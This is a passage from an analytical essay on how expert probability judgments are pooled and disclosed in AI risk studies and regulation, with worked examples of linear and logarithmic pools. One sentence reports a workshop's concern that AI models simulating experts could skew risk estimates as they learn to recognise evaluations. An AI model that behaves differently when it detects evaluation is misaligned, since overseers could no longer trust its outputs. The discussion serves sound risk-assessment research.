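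Employers create a different problem because they have power over the expert. A safety researcher at an AI company may hesitate to assign a high probability to a risk from the company's next model. The economic survey has a milder form of this problem. When a forecaster changes jobs, the Philadelphia Fed has to judge whether the forecast belongs more to the person or to the firm. If it seems to be the firm's, the firm keeps the identification number and the forecaster gets a new one.

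An AI panel should ask each member directly whether the answer is their own or their employer's. A rule without exceptions, like the survey's, also lets an expert tell a manager that the organisers will not confirm whose answers are whose, though the manager can still ask the expert. CCSP concedes that funding, politics or earlier public statements can always influence an answer. If there are enough company employees to keep any one of them from being identified, the analyst can publish the employees' pooled estimate next to everyone else's so that readers can check whether it is lower.

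Critics also worry that a journalist or campaigner will quote the most extreme expert and ignore the rest, and this will sometimes happen. But anyone can reply that eleven of the twelve experts gave a much lower figure, which is possible only if every answer is public. One high estimate can also supply almost all of a linear pool's mean, so an author who publishes only that mean may be relaying the most extreme expert's view without saying so. The author can help by stating, in the sentence that reports the extreme answer, how many experts fall on each side of any threshold.

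A report can name a main estimate and still publish each expert's judgment. This answers the remaining objection, which the Advisory Committee raised about the pipe-break draft, that users need one answer. The Philadelphia Fed releases a mean and a median along with the individual forecasts, so a user who wants a single number can take one. The individual judgments are most useful to someone facing a decision like the $20 million safeguard, where a single figure hides the disagreement among experts that matters to the decision.

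### What each format lets a reader recompute

Authors can release individual judgments as percentile tables, overlaid curves, machine-readable files or written reasons.

| Format | What a reader can recompute | What a reader cannot recompute |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile table, with each expert's mean | The linear pool's mean and the quantile averages at the listed percentiles, with any weights. Both full pools, after assuming a shape for each curve | The tail above the highest listed percentile |
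| Overlaid curves on one chart | Rough percentiles, read off by eye | Any pool to a useful accuracy, and usually the far tail |
| Machine-readable file of full distributions, with one code per expert | Both pools, any weights, any cut-off, and pooling at any step of a chain | Whether an expert had a good reason |
| Written reasons | No figures | Any pool |

A percentile table can mislead readers if it omits the means. An expert on the undecided panel would report a 5th percentile of about $0.17 million, a median of $10 million and a 95th percentile of $600 million. A lognormal fits all three perfectly, but its mean is about 60% too high, as with the earlier two-peaked pool. Readers would see the two peaks in a plot of the curve, but they couldn't detect the problem from the table unless it included the mean.

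Overlaid curves are the quickest way to see camps, but they become unreadable beyond perhaps six or eight experts. Morgan and Keith's rows of boxes give each expert a separate line, and 24 experts still fit on a page. For risks that range over several powers of ten, the axis should be logarithmic, because on a linear scale the low camp's answers would be invisible beside an answer of $1 billion.

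Readers can recalculate the most from a data file, provided they can interpret it. The file needs the exact question, the period, the units, the shape of the distribution the analyst fitted to each answer, any changes made before pooling, and the reason for any blank. In the flame-retardant study, the experts complained that they could choose "very low confidence" but not "I don't know" or "outside my expertise". If a file recorded all three the same way, readers could mistake an abstention for an opinion.

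Written reasons help readers decide how to use the numbers. In the fraud example, a sentence such as "I assume that the banks will adopt the check" shows readers that the two distributions rest on rival assumptions. They can then replace the experts' certainty with a better forecast of what the banks will do. Reasons matter even more if Millner, Calel and colleagues, in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists uncertainty*, are right to question whether a single probability distribution can represent what a scientist knows. An expert who gives a smooth curve for a question they barely understand can use the written reasons to explain how little they know.

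## What AI risk studies and reporting rules disclose now

Two recent studies of AI risk asked panels of experts for numerical estimates and published one combined result per question. Both combined the estimates with an equally weighted linear pool, though they called it something else. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from the risk-management group SaferAI, estimates the damage from cyberattacks that use AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272-expert survey, estimates the chance of catastrophe from 24 kinds of AI risk.

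| | SaferAI cyber models | 272-expert survey |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Expected damage per year, in dollars | Chance of each of five levels of harm by 2030 |
| Experts | Nine people for one of nine attack types, plus simulated experts played by a language model | 34 to 163 people for each risk |
| Name given to the result | Mixture distribution | Panel mean |
| Pooling rule and weights | Linear pool, equal weights | Linear pool, equal weights among those who rated the risk |
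| Aggregation point | After each expert's whole chain of steps | The final answer, since there is no chain |
| Individual answers | Written reasons, but no promise of the nine people's numbers | Data listed as public |

### SaferAI's cyber models

SaferAI's team built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Human experts provided estimates for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed.

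In both rounds, the nine experts estimated each of the model's ten uncertain factors for five levels of AI ability, which the team defined by the hardest hacking task an AI system could solve. Each of these 50 estimates consisted of a best guess, a low value, a high value and a confidence level, so one expert supplied up to 200 numbers per round.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. It is therefore widest in the scenarios that matter most for future policy, where the choice between linear and logarithmic pooling should also matter most.

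A few answers looked odd. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline, the estimate for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. Another gave the same estimate at every level of AI ability. They may have had reasons, or they may have misread the question. Under uniform sampling, each expert still supplies one draw in nine.

The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The rank correlation between the two, calculated for each expert, ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. An expert with a correlation near 0.08 is about as sure when far from the group as when close to it. That would be a problem for a logarithmic pool of this panel, because a narrow range gives an expert more influence whether or not the expert's confidence is justified.

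The published charts show the mean damage with AI divided by the mean damage without it, with an error bar for the middle half of the simulated values. For the human panel, the mean lies above that middle half, so more than three quarters of the simulated values are below the figure readers are most likely to quote. This happens with a lognormal distribution when its error factor is above about 9. The 95th percentile and each expert's mean would be more useful to a reader who cares about the tail.

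### When the simulated experts replace the people

To estimate risk factors in bulk, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, simulate five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, which both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

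Differences of that size multiply. Three of the four main factors are quantities, and if all three were 70% lower, the product would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the human figure, or about 37 times lower. The reported gap is smaller than this worst case, but the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. Replacing the human panel with a simulated one can therefore change the answer as much as changing the pooling rule.

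The simulated experts also agreed more closely than the people did. The team notes that this could be real agreement or a lack of variety among the personas. Lack of variety seems at least as likely, since all five share one model and its training. A pooled curve from such a panel will show less uncertainty than it should.

Current AI appeared to reduce the risk in two of the nine models, those for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The team's explanation is that the personas argued that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, and that they gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the skewed baseline. Such ranges can lower the mean even if no one believes that the risk has fallen. Suppose the baseline has a median of $10 million and a 95th percentile of $200 million, and the estimate with AI has a median of $12 million and a 95th percentile of $40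 million. If both distributions are lognormal, the median rises by 20% while the mean falls by 70%, from $52 million to $16 million.

The two SaferAI papers also describe different ways of combining the personas' estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* takes their arithmetic mean, while the cyber paper draws every factor in a run from one expert. An analyst who averages each factor and then multiplies is aggregating at each step rather than at the end of the chain.

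### What "90% confident" means for a panel

SaferAI's researchers want their models to support statements such as that, if an AI system scores above a certain mark on a benchmark, we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. That confidence is the pooled judgment of a panel of experts, so whether the statement is true depends on the pooling rule.

Suppose eight of nine equally weighted experts are 99% sure that the damage would exceed $1 billion, and the ninth gives it a 5% chance. The linear pool gives 88.6%, which is below the required 90%, so the claim fails. The logarithmic pool gives 97.7%, so the claim passes. Here the linear pool is the less alarming of the two. If any one of the nine gives less than a 10% chance, the linear pool stays below 90% even if the other eight are certain.

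A reader could check such a claim with nine numbers, one from each expert. The SaferAI team argues that publishing specific figures lets experts pinpoint where they disagree, which is a good reason to release those nine. But the team lists other materials for release: a sample of the baseline models, the experts' written reasons, the prompts and code for the simulated experts, and a tool for viewing the results. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet, so the missing answers matter less now than they will if a regulator adopts the method.

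### How the 272-expert survey pools its answers

The survey ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. The organisers asked experts to rate only the risks they knew about. The analysts averaged the points the experts put on each level of harm, producing a linear pool, which the study calls a panel mean. For the survey's other questions, about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, they report medians.

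The five risks with the highest average severity, if organisations and governments add no new safeguards, are these:

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
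| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

Three risks have the same average severity, but their chances of catastrophe differ by up to five percentage points. A ranking by average severity would not show this difference.

The reported intervals, such as "16.9% to 26.4%", are bootstrap intervals, which measure how much the panel's average depends on which experts happened to take part. To compute them, the analysts redraw the panel many times from its own members, allowing repeats, and record how far the average moves. Readers may mistake these intervals for the range of opinion on the panel, but the individual answers are spread much more widely. The study reports that the experts diverge sharply on how much probability to place on catastrophe.

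### What a logarithmic pool of the survey might be

The published interval gives a rough idea of that spread. For dangerous capabilities, it is 9.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. The standard deviation of the answers is the standard error times the square root of the number of experts. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so the standard deviation is somewhere between 14 and 31 points.

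We can estimate a logarithmic pool by assuming that the experts' answers follow a beta distribution with a mean of 21.5% and one of these standard deviations, then averaging the log odds over that distribution.

| Experts who rated the risk | Standard deviation of their answers | Linear pool | Estimated logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 14 points | 21.5% | 17% |
| 163 | 31 points | 21.5% | Under 1% |

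These estimates assume a shape for the distribution of the experts' answers, and the lower one supposes that many experts answered very close to zero. They also treat catastrophe as a yes/no question. Still, the same published mean and interval are compatible with logarithmic pools that differ by a factor of more than 20. The number of experts, which the supplementary materials give, narrows the range, but calculating the actual pool requires each expert's individual answers. The study lists all of its data as publicly available, while its statement on competing interests describes the experts' contributions as de-identified and reported only in aggregate.

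Zeros would also be a problem for logarithmic pooling. Up to 163 people each distributed 100 points, and some probably put none on "catastrophic". The logarithmic pool would then give that category a probability of zero unless the analyst replaced those answers with a small number.

The choice of pooling rule could change the survey's headline that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If every expert's answer is below 50%, the logarithmic pool can't be higher than the linear pool, so the count would fall or stay the same. The second headline, that five risks stay above 10% even when governments and companies take pragmatic precautions, is more fragile because the averages for those risks are only 11% or 12%. If half of a panel says 4% and the other half says 20%, the linear pool is 12% and the logarithmic pool is 9.3%, so a change of rule could move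 a risk across the 10% level. The study describes 10% as a reference level and warns that small changes in the definitions of harm could also move individual risks across it.

### Other limits on the survey's averages

Adding up the probabilities of the 18 risks would not give a reliable total. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all came from the same underlying event, it would be 10%. The researchers expect the risks to be correlated, but the survey did not measure their joint probability. It can't be recovered from the answers, because each expert rated the risks one at a time.

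The experts may also have answered slightly different questions. The organisers kept the description of pragmatic precautions short to avoid anchoring people on a particular budget, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. Some of the panel's spread in that scenario may therefore come from differences of interpretation, which no pooling rule can remove.

Between rounds, experts saw histograms of one another's answers and read anonymous comments. By the final round, some had presumably moved towards colleagues whose arguments they found convincing. This weakens the case for treating their answers as rival theories and using a linear pool, but it is not enough to justify a logarithmic pool, because the experts could not share everything they knew through the comments.

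Who sits on the panel may matter more than any of this. The survey notes that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) do. It cites earlier forecasting tournaments in which the estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%. The comparison is loose, because at least one of those tournaments counted only events that killed 800 million people, while the survey's threshold was one million. The survey describes its averages as consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but the two pools can also differ from each other by about a factor of ten.

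### What the field has agreed about aggregation

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which reports on a workshop of 22 specialists, is the best recent guide to what researchers consider settled, and it shows that very little is settled about pooling expert judgments. The report treats aggregation as part of elicitation but recommends no formula for it. Its research priorities include methods for combining the outputs of several risk models and for communicating disagreement between them.

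The report mentions Bayesian model averaging, which weather and climate scientists use, as a candidate for combining models. It is a linear pool whose weights come from each model's past success.

Weather forecasters can update such weights every day because they see how their forecasts turn out. Catastrophic AI risk has no comparable outcomes, so the weights would stay where the analyst first set them, and the method would be an ordinary weighted average despite its sophisticated name.

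Workshop participants were cautious about elicitation itself. Because suitable experts are scarce, some saw skilled forecasters as a partial substitute, though it is unclear whether forecasters can judge how much an AI system would help with one technical step of an attack. Participants were divided about using AI models to simulate experts. Besides questioning the accuracy of this approach, the report warns that it is circular, because the model estimating the risk has the same architecture as the models being assessed. As AI systems become better at recognising evaluations, their estimates could also become biased in ways that are hard to detect. The report suggests that analysts rely on experts partly because existing evaluations of AI systems measure the wrong things, in which case improving those evaluations would help more than improving how expert estimates are averaged.

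According to the report, two models can give different estimates of damage and still rank one safeguard above another. An author can apply the same check to two pools. If both rank the same risk or safeguard first, a reader who only needs a ranking can ignore the choice of formula. In the survey, dangerous capabilities lead weapons and cyberattacks by only half a percentage point, so that order could easily change.

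The workshop also discussed secrecy, which complicates the case for publishing individual answers. Participants favoured sharing general findings widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies, since a detailed model of an attack could help an attacker. An expert's estimate for one step might reveal which step is hardest, but their figure for the whole chain reveals much less. A study that pools the experts' figures for the whole chain can therefore publish each of those figures and restrict the rest.

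### What the rules require

European and American lawmakers have started to require risk assessments from the developers of the most advanced AI models. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the lawmakers have largely left the methods undefined.

| Rule | What it asks of developers | How specific it is about numbers |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods | Does not define "state of the art" |
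| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Assess catastrophic risk, and publish the assessments and the safeguards tied to them | Gives severity thresholds: more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework for severe harms and report critical safety incidents | Concerns frameworks and incidents, not estimates |

The EU code comes closest to requiring an estimate, since it has separate requirements for risk estimation and risk modelling. But researchers have not agreed on what the state of the art is, so a developer could defend averaging its experts' probabilities, multiplying their odds or taking the median. The workshop report describes no rule requiring a developer to name its pooling method or release its experts' answers. New York's law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE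 Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

California's thresholds specify how severe an event must be, and the test is whether a risk could plausibly contribute to one. A developer can apply that test without estimating a probability, so it doesn't need to pool expert judgments. By contrast, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites a US aviation rule requiring that failures preventing a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. An aircraft manufacturer that relied on expert judgment for such a figure would have to choose how to combine the experts' estimates.

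Neither AI study can supply a probability for California's definition. The survey's "substantial" level covers 1 to 99 casualties and its "severe" level covers losses of $100 million to $10 billion, so the legal threshold of 50 deaths falls inside the first level and the $1 billion threshold falls inside the second. The survey's "catastrophic" level also includes harms that the legal thresholds do not count, such as the collapse of democratic institutions. SaferAI's models add up a year's damage from many attacks. A thousand ransomware attacks costing $1 million each would total $1 billion, although each attack would fall far below the threshold. Anyone who wanted a probability for California's definition would have to ask experts about that definition specifically.

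Developers' own safety frameworks mostly avoid the issue in the same way. They set capability thresholds, such as whether a model would give "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon, and list the safeguards that apply when a model crosses one. These thresholds are based on what a model can do, not on how likely harm is. They are easier to test than a probability, but readers cannot use them to compare companies' remaining risk.

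The workshop participants also worried about who would produce the numbers if regulators asked for them. Some wanted developers to build the baseline risk models and outside evaluators to challenge them. The report notes that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to present their systems' risks as low. If a rule doesn't specify the pooling method, a developer whose panel gives 3.7% under one pool and 1.03% under the other could truthfully publish only the second figure as the combined judgment of its experts.

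## What an AI risk report should disclose, with a worked example

Current rules don't specify a pooling method, so developers decide how much of their method to publish. For each choice in the method, an author can ask whether a different, defensible choice could move the figure across a decision threshold, and whether a reader could detect that without the author's help.

If a choice could move the figure across the threshold and the reader could not work out that choice from other published figures, the author must state it in the main text. The author should state it even if the reader could work it out, because a short clause saves the reader a long calculation. A choice that cannot move the figure across the threshold can go in an appendix.

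The test needs a stated threshold because formulas can give different figures and still lead to the same decision.

### Five experts and one threshold

Suppose a company wants to know how often AI-assisted attacks would shut down a country's payment system for at least a day if it released its new model. It has promised not to release the model if the mean frequency is above one such shutdown per 100 years. Five experts each estimate the number of serious attempts per year and the chance that an attempt succeeds. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert gives that chance as a single number.

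| Expert | Attempts per year, median | Attempts per year, 95th percentile | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Successes per 100 years, median | Successes per 100 years, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 1% | 2 | 5.33 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 0.4% | 0.4 | 1.07 |
| C | 0.5 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| D | 0.5 | 5 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| E | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The means are calculated by assuming lognormal distributions. Experts A to D have an error factor of 10, so their means are 2.66 times their medians. E's error factor is 5, so E's mean is 1.61 times the median.

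With equal weights, the linear pool's mean is 1.4 attacks per 100 years and the logarithmic pool's mean is 0.30. The company has to hold the model back under linear pooling but can release it under logarithmic pooling.

### Ranking the choices

The next table changes one choice at a time. All figures are mean attacks per 100 years, and the threshold is 1.

| Choice | Alternative | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
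|---|---|---|---|
| None | The calculation above | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| Panel | Leave out D and E | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Panel | Leave out A | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Adjustment for overconfidence | Treat the experts' 90% ranges as 70% ranges | 6.4 | 1.03 |
| Adjustment of a very low answer | Enter E's chance of success as 0.01% | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Weights | 10% for A, 22.5% for each of the others | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Aggregation point | Pool the attempts and the chances separately, then multiply | 0.92 | 0.37 |
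| Cut-off | Cut each curve at its 99th percentile | 1.3 | 0.28 |

The author must state the following, in order of importance:

1. The pooling rule and the result under the other rule. This choice alone changes the decision, and a reader who sees one mean cannot calculate the other.
2. Each expert's answers, under a code. Besides showing the disagreement, they let a reader check several of the other choices.
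3. How the organisers chose the panel, who declined, and who has a stake in the result. Leaving out D and E moves even the logarithmic pool above the threshold. The published answers cannot show who is missing.
4. Every adjustment to an answer. If the table contains only the adjusted answers, a reader has no way to recover the originals.

The author should also state these:

5. The weights. With the individual answers, a reader can find out by trial that equal weights do not reproduce a published mean of 0.96.
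6. The aggregation point. A reader can check it in the same way if the table shows each step.

If the company withholds the individual answers, both of these move up to the first group, because the reader can no longer test anything.

In this example, the fitted shape and the cut-off can go in an appendix, because cutting the tails at the 99th percentile barely changes the linear mean, and cutting at the 95th still leaves it at 1.1. Both would belong in the main text if the experts had error factors of 100 or 1,000, or if the mean were within about 30% of the threshold. The appendix can also hold the training material, the code and the experts' first-round answers.

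First-round answers are useful because experts influence one another. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the organisers take the median of the first-round estimates and use the results to guide the discussion, so second-round answers may cluster more closely than the experts' separate opinions did. FSANZ (2024), the food standards agency for Australia and New Zealand, lets experts revise their answers privately without having to say whether they did, so only a comparison of the two rounds shows how far the discussion moved the panel.

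Health economics already has a list like this one. *Reporting guidelines for the use of expert judgement in model-based economic evaluations* (Iglesias Urrutia, Thompson and Rogowski, 2016) gives 16 reporting criteria for elicitation studies, developed through a two-round survey. They include the aggregation method and both the individual and combined estimates, but not the result under a second aggregation method, which is the first item on the list above.

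### Two disclosures of the same estimate

The company could publish this:

> A panel of five leading experts estimated how often an AI-assisted attack would shut down the national payment system for a day or more. Their combined estimate is 0.30 attacks per 100 years (90% interval: 0.017 to 1.1), well below our threshold of one.

The numbers are correct for the logarithmic pool, but a reader cannot tell that another standard rule gives a figure almost five times higher, or that two of the five experts, A and B, give mean frequencies above the threshold.

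A complete version would print the table of the experts' answers, followed by this text:

> Five experts estimated how often an AI-assisted attack would shut down the national payment system for at least 24 hours in 2027 if we release the model with its present safeguards. The linear pool's mean is 1.4 attacks per 100 years, above our threshold of 1, and the logarithmic pool's mean is 0.30, below it. We are treating the threshold as exceeded, because before the interviews we chose the linear pool as our main figure for calculating expected losses. Expert A supplies 74% of the linear mean, which falls below the threshold if A's weight is under 11%. A expects attackers to exploit login software that most banks share, and the other experts have not ruled this out. We gave each expert a weight of one fifth, calculated each one's frequency of successful attacks, and then pooled the five results.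 Pooling the attempts and the chances of success separately gives a linear mean of 0.92. We fitted lognormal curves and did not cut their tails. Expert E first put the chance of success at zero, then gave 0.1% when we asked for a number, and we used the second answer. We did not correct for overconfidence. If the experts' 90% ranges should be treated as 70% ranges, the linear mean is 6.4 and the logarithmic mean is 1.03. An outside contractor invited 14 people who met criteria we had published in advance, and nine declined, including all three bank security specialists. Two of the five panelists work for us. Without them, the linear mean would be between 0.28 and 2.3, depending on which two they are. The contractor holds the list that matches names to codes.

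The text takes less than a page. It doesn't settle whether A is right, but a regulator can see from it that the shared login software should be investigated. The three specialists best placed to judge it were among those who declined.

### Checking the figures

An auditor can start with the linear pool. The five means in the last column of the experts' table sum to 7.23, so their average is 1.4. A's share of the sum is 5.33 / 7.23, or 74%.

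The logarithmic pool takes a few more steps. The variance on the logarithmic scale is 1.96 for A to D and 0.96 for E.

- The average of the five values of 1/σ² is (4 × 0.510 + 1.044) / 5 = 0.617, so the pool's σ² is 1.62.
- The pool's median, from the weighted formula, is 0.134 attacks per 100 years.
- The mean is 0.134 × exp(1.62 / 2) = 0.30.

If the company's figure is 0.48 instead, the analyst probably took the geometric mean of the experts' five means. That is a different calculation, and the company should describe it as such.

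To check the aggregation point, the auditor separately averages the mean numbers of attempts (2.20 a year) and the chances of success (0.42%), then multiplies the two averages to get 0.92 expected successes per 100 years.

The arithmetic can be right even if the inputs are wrong, so the auditor also needs the confidential records. Experts can also check the inputs. Under *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), from the EU's food safety agency, EFSA, each expert can request a written summary of what they contributed and how the analysts used it. In the simplest version, the organisers tell each expert their own code, so they can find their row in the published table and object if it is wrong. The agency also requires analysts to show experts any edits to their answers, and includes participants' complaints about the result in the technical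 record.

The auditor should then check the invitation list against the criteria for gaps. EFSA asks organisers to document their contacts with possible experts because a group's refusal to take part can bias the panel. The published criteria also let others repeat the exercise with a different panel.

Finally, the auditor checks when the company chose its rule. If it chose the rule after seeing the answers, the report should give the 1.4 and the 0.30 equal prominence, whatever reason the company gives.

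The auditor has to be independent of the company. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* objected to an organisation auditing a developer it had previously sold services to, and they listed the random assignment of evaluators as a research priority. The NRC set a precedent for close scrutiny by a regulator when it told the US Department of Energy, in its *Branch technical position on the use of expert elicitation*, that it would closely examine the expert judgment in any application to build a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain.

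### How omissions show

Some omissions leave traces in the published numbers.

Readers learn very little from a mean described only as a "combined estimate", because experts' judgments can be combined in many ways. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters (2025)*, a review of clinical trials, found ten methods in use. In the rare-disease studies, 8 of 14 publications used a group discussion that ended in an agreed distribution, which involves no formula.

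A reader of the short disclosure can still narrow down the method. The geometric midpoint of the interval from 0.017 to 1.1 is 0.14. A lognormal distribution with that median and interval has a mean of about 0.31, close to the published 0.30. A linear pool of five experts whose medians differ by a factor of 100 would be unlikely to match a lognormal this closely, so the company probably used a logarithmic pool or averaged the experts' quantiles on the log scale.

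**A narrow interval from a divided panel.** The linear pool's 90% interval runs from 0.009 to 6.0, and its upper end is over five times that of the published interval. The auditor can also compare the published interval with the experts' medians. Expert A's median is 2, almost double the published upper end. When an expert's median falls outside the published interval, the author should explain why.

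A report can also measure the division between two experts by how much their distributions overlap. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes free software that calculates this overlap on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). Penn's formula for normal curves, applied on the logarithmic scale, gives an overlap of 0.85 between A and B but only 0.16 between A and E. When a panel's answers split into two groups, EFSA calls for another round or for referring the result back to the scientists who asked the question.

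Suppose the company used the linear pool last year and uses the logarithmic pool this year, with the same panel and the same answers. The published risk falls from 1.4 to 0.30, a drop of 79%. Even if every expert had doubled their estimate, the new figure would be 0.60, and the company could announce a 58% reduction.

The auditor should recalculate last year's figure under this year's rule, weights and corrections. If the panel's membership has changed, the auditor can limit the comparison to experts who served on both panels. The recalculation is unnecessary if the company publishes both pools every year. The workshop participants wanted analysts to update risk models when the evidence changes, for example after the release of a much more capable model. A report should list changes of formula separately from changes in evidence.

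### Objections to disclosing this much

**False precision.** Publishing 0.30 and 1.4 together shows readers that the panel's answers cannot settle which side of the threshold the risk is on. The short disclosure is the falsely precise one. Some critics would say that the company should not publish 1.4 when the experts are close to guessing. The workshop participants gave a related warning that very detailed models can give a false sense of accuracy where data are poor, and they saw more value in order-of-magnitude estimates.

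The company still has to decide whether to release the model. The workshop participants suggested that enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher estimates may be enough for ranking safeguards. On that view, the company should base this decision on the higher figure, whichever pooling rule produces it.

The additional work of disclosure is mostly in keeping records, including records of the company's own adjustments, which it should keep anyway. Recruiting and interviewing the experts takes weeks, but computing a second pool from the same answers takes minutes. The software that Penn describes computes both pools and can generate a justification document for a regulator.

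A full elicitation for every number in a large model would be too expensive. EFSA recommends quickly and roughly assessing every uncertain input, calculating which ones matter most, and running a full elicitation only for those. Its guidance on uncertainty also lets assessors scale their methods to the time available, which can be days for an urgent request and years for a complex one. An AI company could similarly limit full disclosure to the figures it compares with a threshold.

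If publishing the chances of success would be a security risk, the company can publish only each expert's frequency of successful attacks. Readers can then recompute 1.4 and 0.30 but not 0.92, so the report has to state the aggregation point and a cleared auditor has to check it.

Legal risk may discourage companies from disclosure more than the threat of attackers does. The workshop participants asked what would protect a developer that discloses a dangerous scenario before a fix exists, and they suggested safe-harbour rules for good-faith reports. Such rules seem sensible for warnings about a scenario, but they should not protect a company that reports a misleading average.

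A company can game the pooled estimate through its choice of experts. If it adds four who share D's opinion, the linear mean falls from 1.4 to 0.92 without anyone giving a dishonest answer, while the logarithmic mean falls only from 0.30 to 0.29. Disclosure can't prevent this, because all nine rows would look genuine. Published selection criteria, a list of refusals and an outside organiser make it harder, and an auditor can ask why the company recruited four people with such similar views.

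**One headline figure.** Users in a hurry need a single answer, as the advisory committee argued about the pipe-break study. An author can give them one by choosing the rule for the main figure in advance. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a study of cybersecurity defences, does this for a panel of eight experts. It plots each expert's curve and reports the mean and median of two linear pools, one with equal weights and one weighted by self-rated expertise. Its main figure is the lowest of these four values, which is the cautious choice because a higher value would mean a more effective defence.

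The method produces one figure and shows the alternatives beside it. But it builds caution into the estimate, and a later user may mistake that caution for the experts' view. The company's disclosure handles this better by naming a main figure, giving the other pool's result in the next sentence, and stating the decision separately.

### Should a regulator fix one rule for all developers?

A fixed pooling rule makes companies' reports easier to compare. If one company reports a logarithmic mean of 0.30 and another a linear mean of 1.4, the public cannot tell whose model is safer, because the two panels may have given identical answers. A fixed rule also prevents a company from computing several pools and publishing the most flattering one. The workshop participants thought that governance by pre-registered thresholds would probably need simpler, more repeatable models and clearer procedures.

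Nuclear regulators have faced the same problem. In a 2011 memo on expert elicitation, the NRC noted that differences between its past studies could affect regulatory decisions, and it described the pipe-break study's method of combining experts as less common. The agency later published *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024).

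The main argument against requiring a fixed pooling rule is that the right rule depends on how the experts reached their answers. Tammet and colleagues show that averaging is exact for rival cases but wrong for separate evidence about the same case. A regulator that required the linear pool would get good answers from some panels and bad ones from others, and developers would have less reason to ask which kind of panel they had. The rule might also stay in force after the research behind it became outdated. EFSA sets out three detailed protocols but treats them as starting points that analysts can adapt to each case.

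A fixed rule would also shift the gaming from the choice of rule to the choice of experts. A company could recruit more experts like D if the linear pool were compulsory, or look for one very confident optimist if the logarithmic pool were. If E's error factor were 2 instead of 5, the logarithmic mean would fall from 0.30 to 0.06, while the linear mean would stay at 1.4.

According to Penn, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials asks companies to show that their conclusions hold under other reasonable starting assumptions, but it does not prescribe software or diagnostics. An AI regulator could take a similar middle course and ask whether the decision is the same under both pools. In the example, the two pools lead to different decisions, so the company would have to explain why A's estimate should or should not determine the outcome.

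This works for a regulator that only reviews explanations. A regulator that sets a numerical limit, such as "no more than one attack per 100 years", must also specify which statistic and which pool to compare with it. It seems best to require a reference calculation that computes both pools with equal weights from each expert's final answer, and to let the developer also present any other method it wants to defend. The regulator would also have to announce in advance what happens when the limit falls between the two pooled results. Letting the developer proceed in that case would mean that only the lower result has to meet the limit, while stopping the developer would mean that both do.
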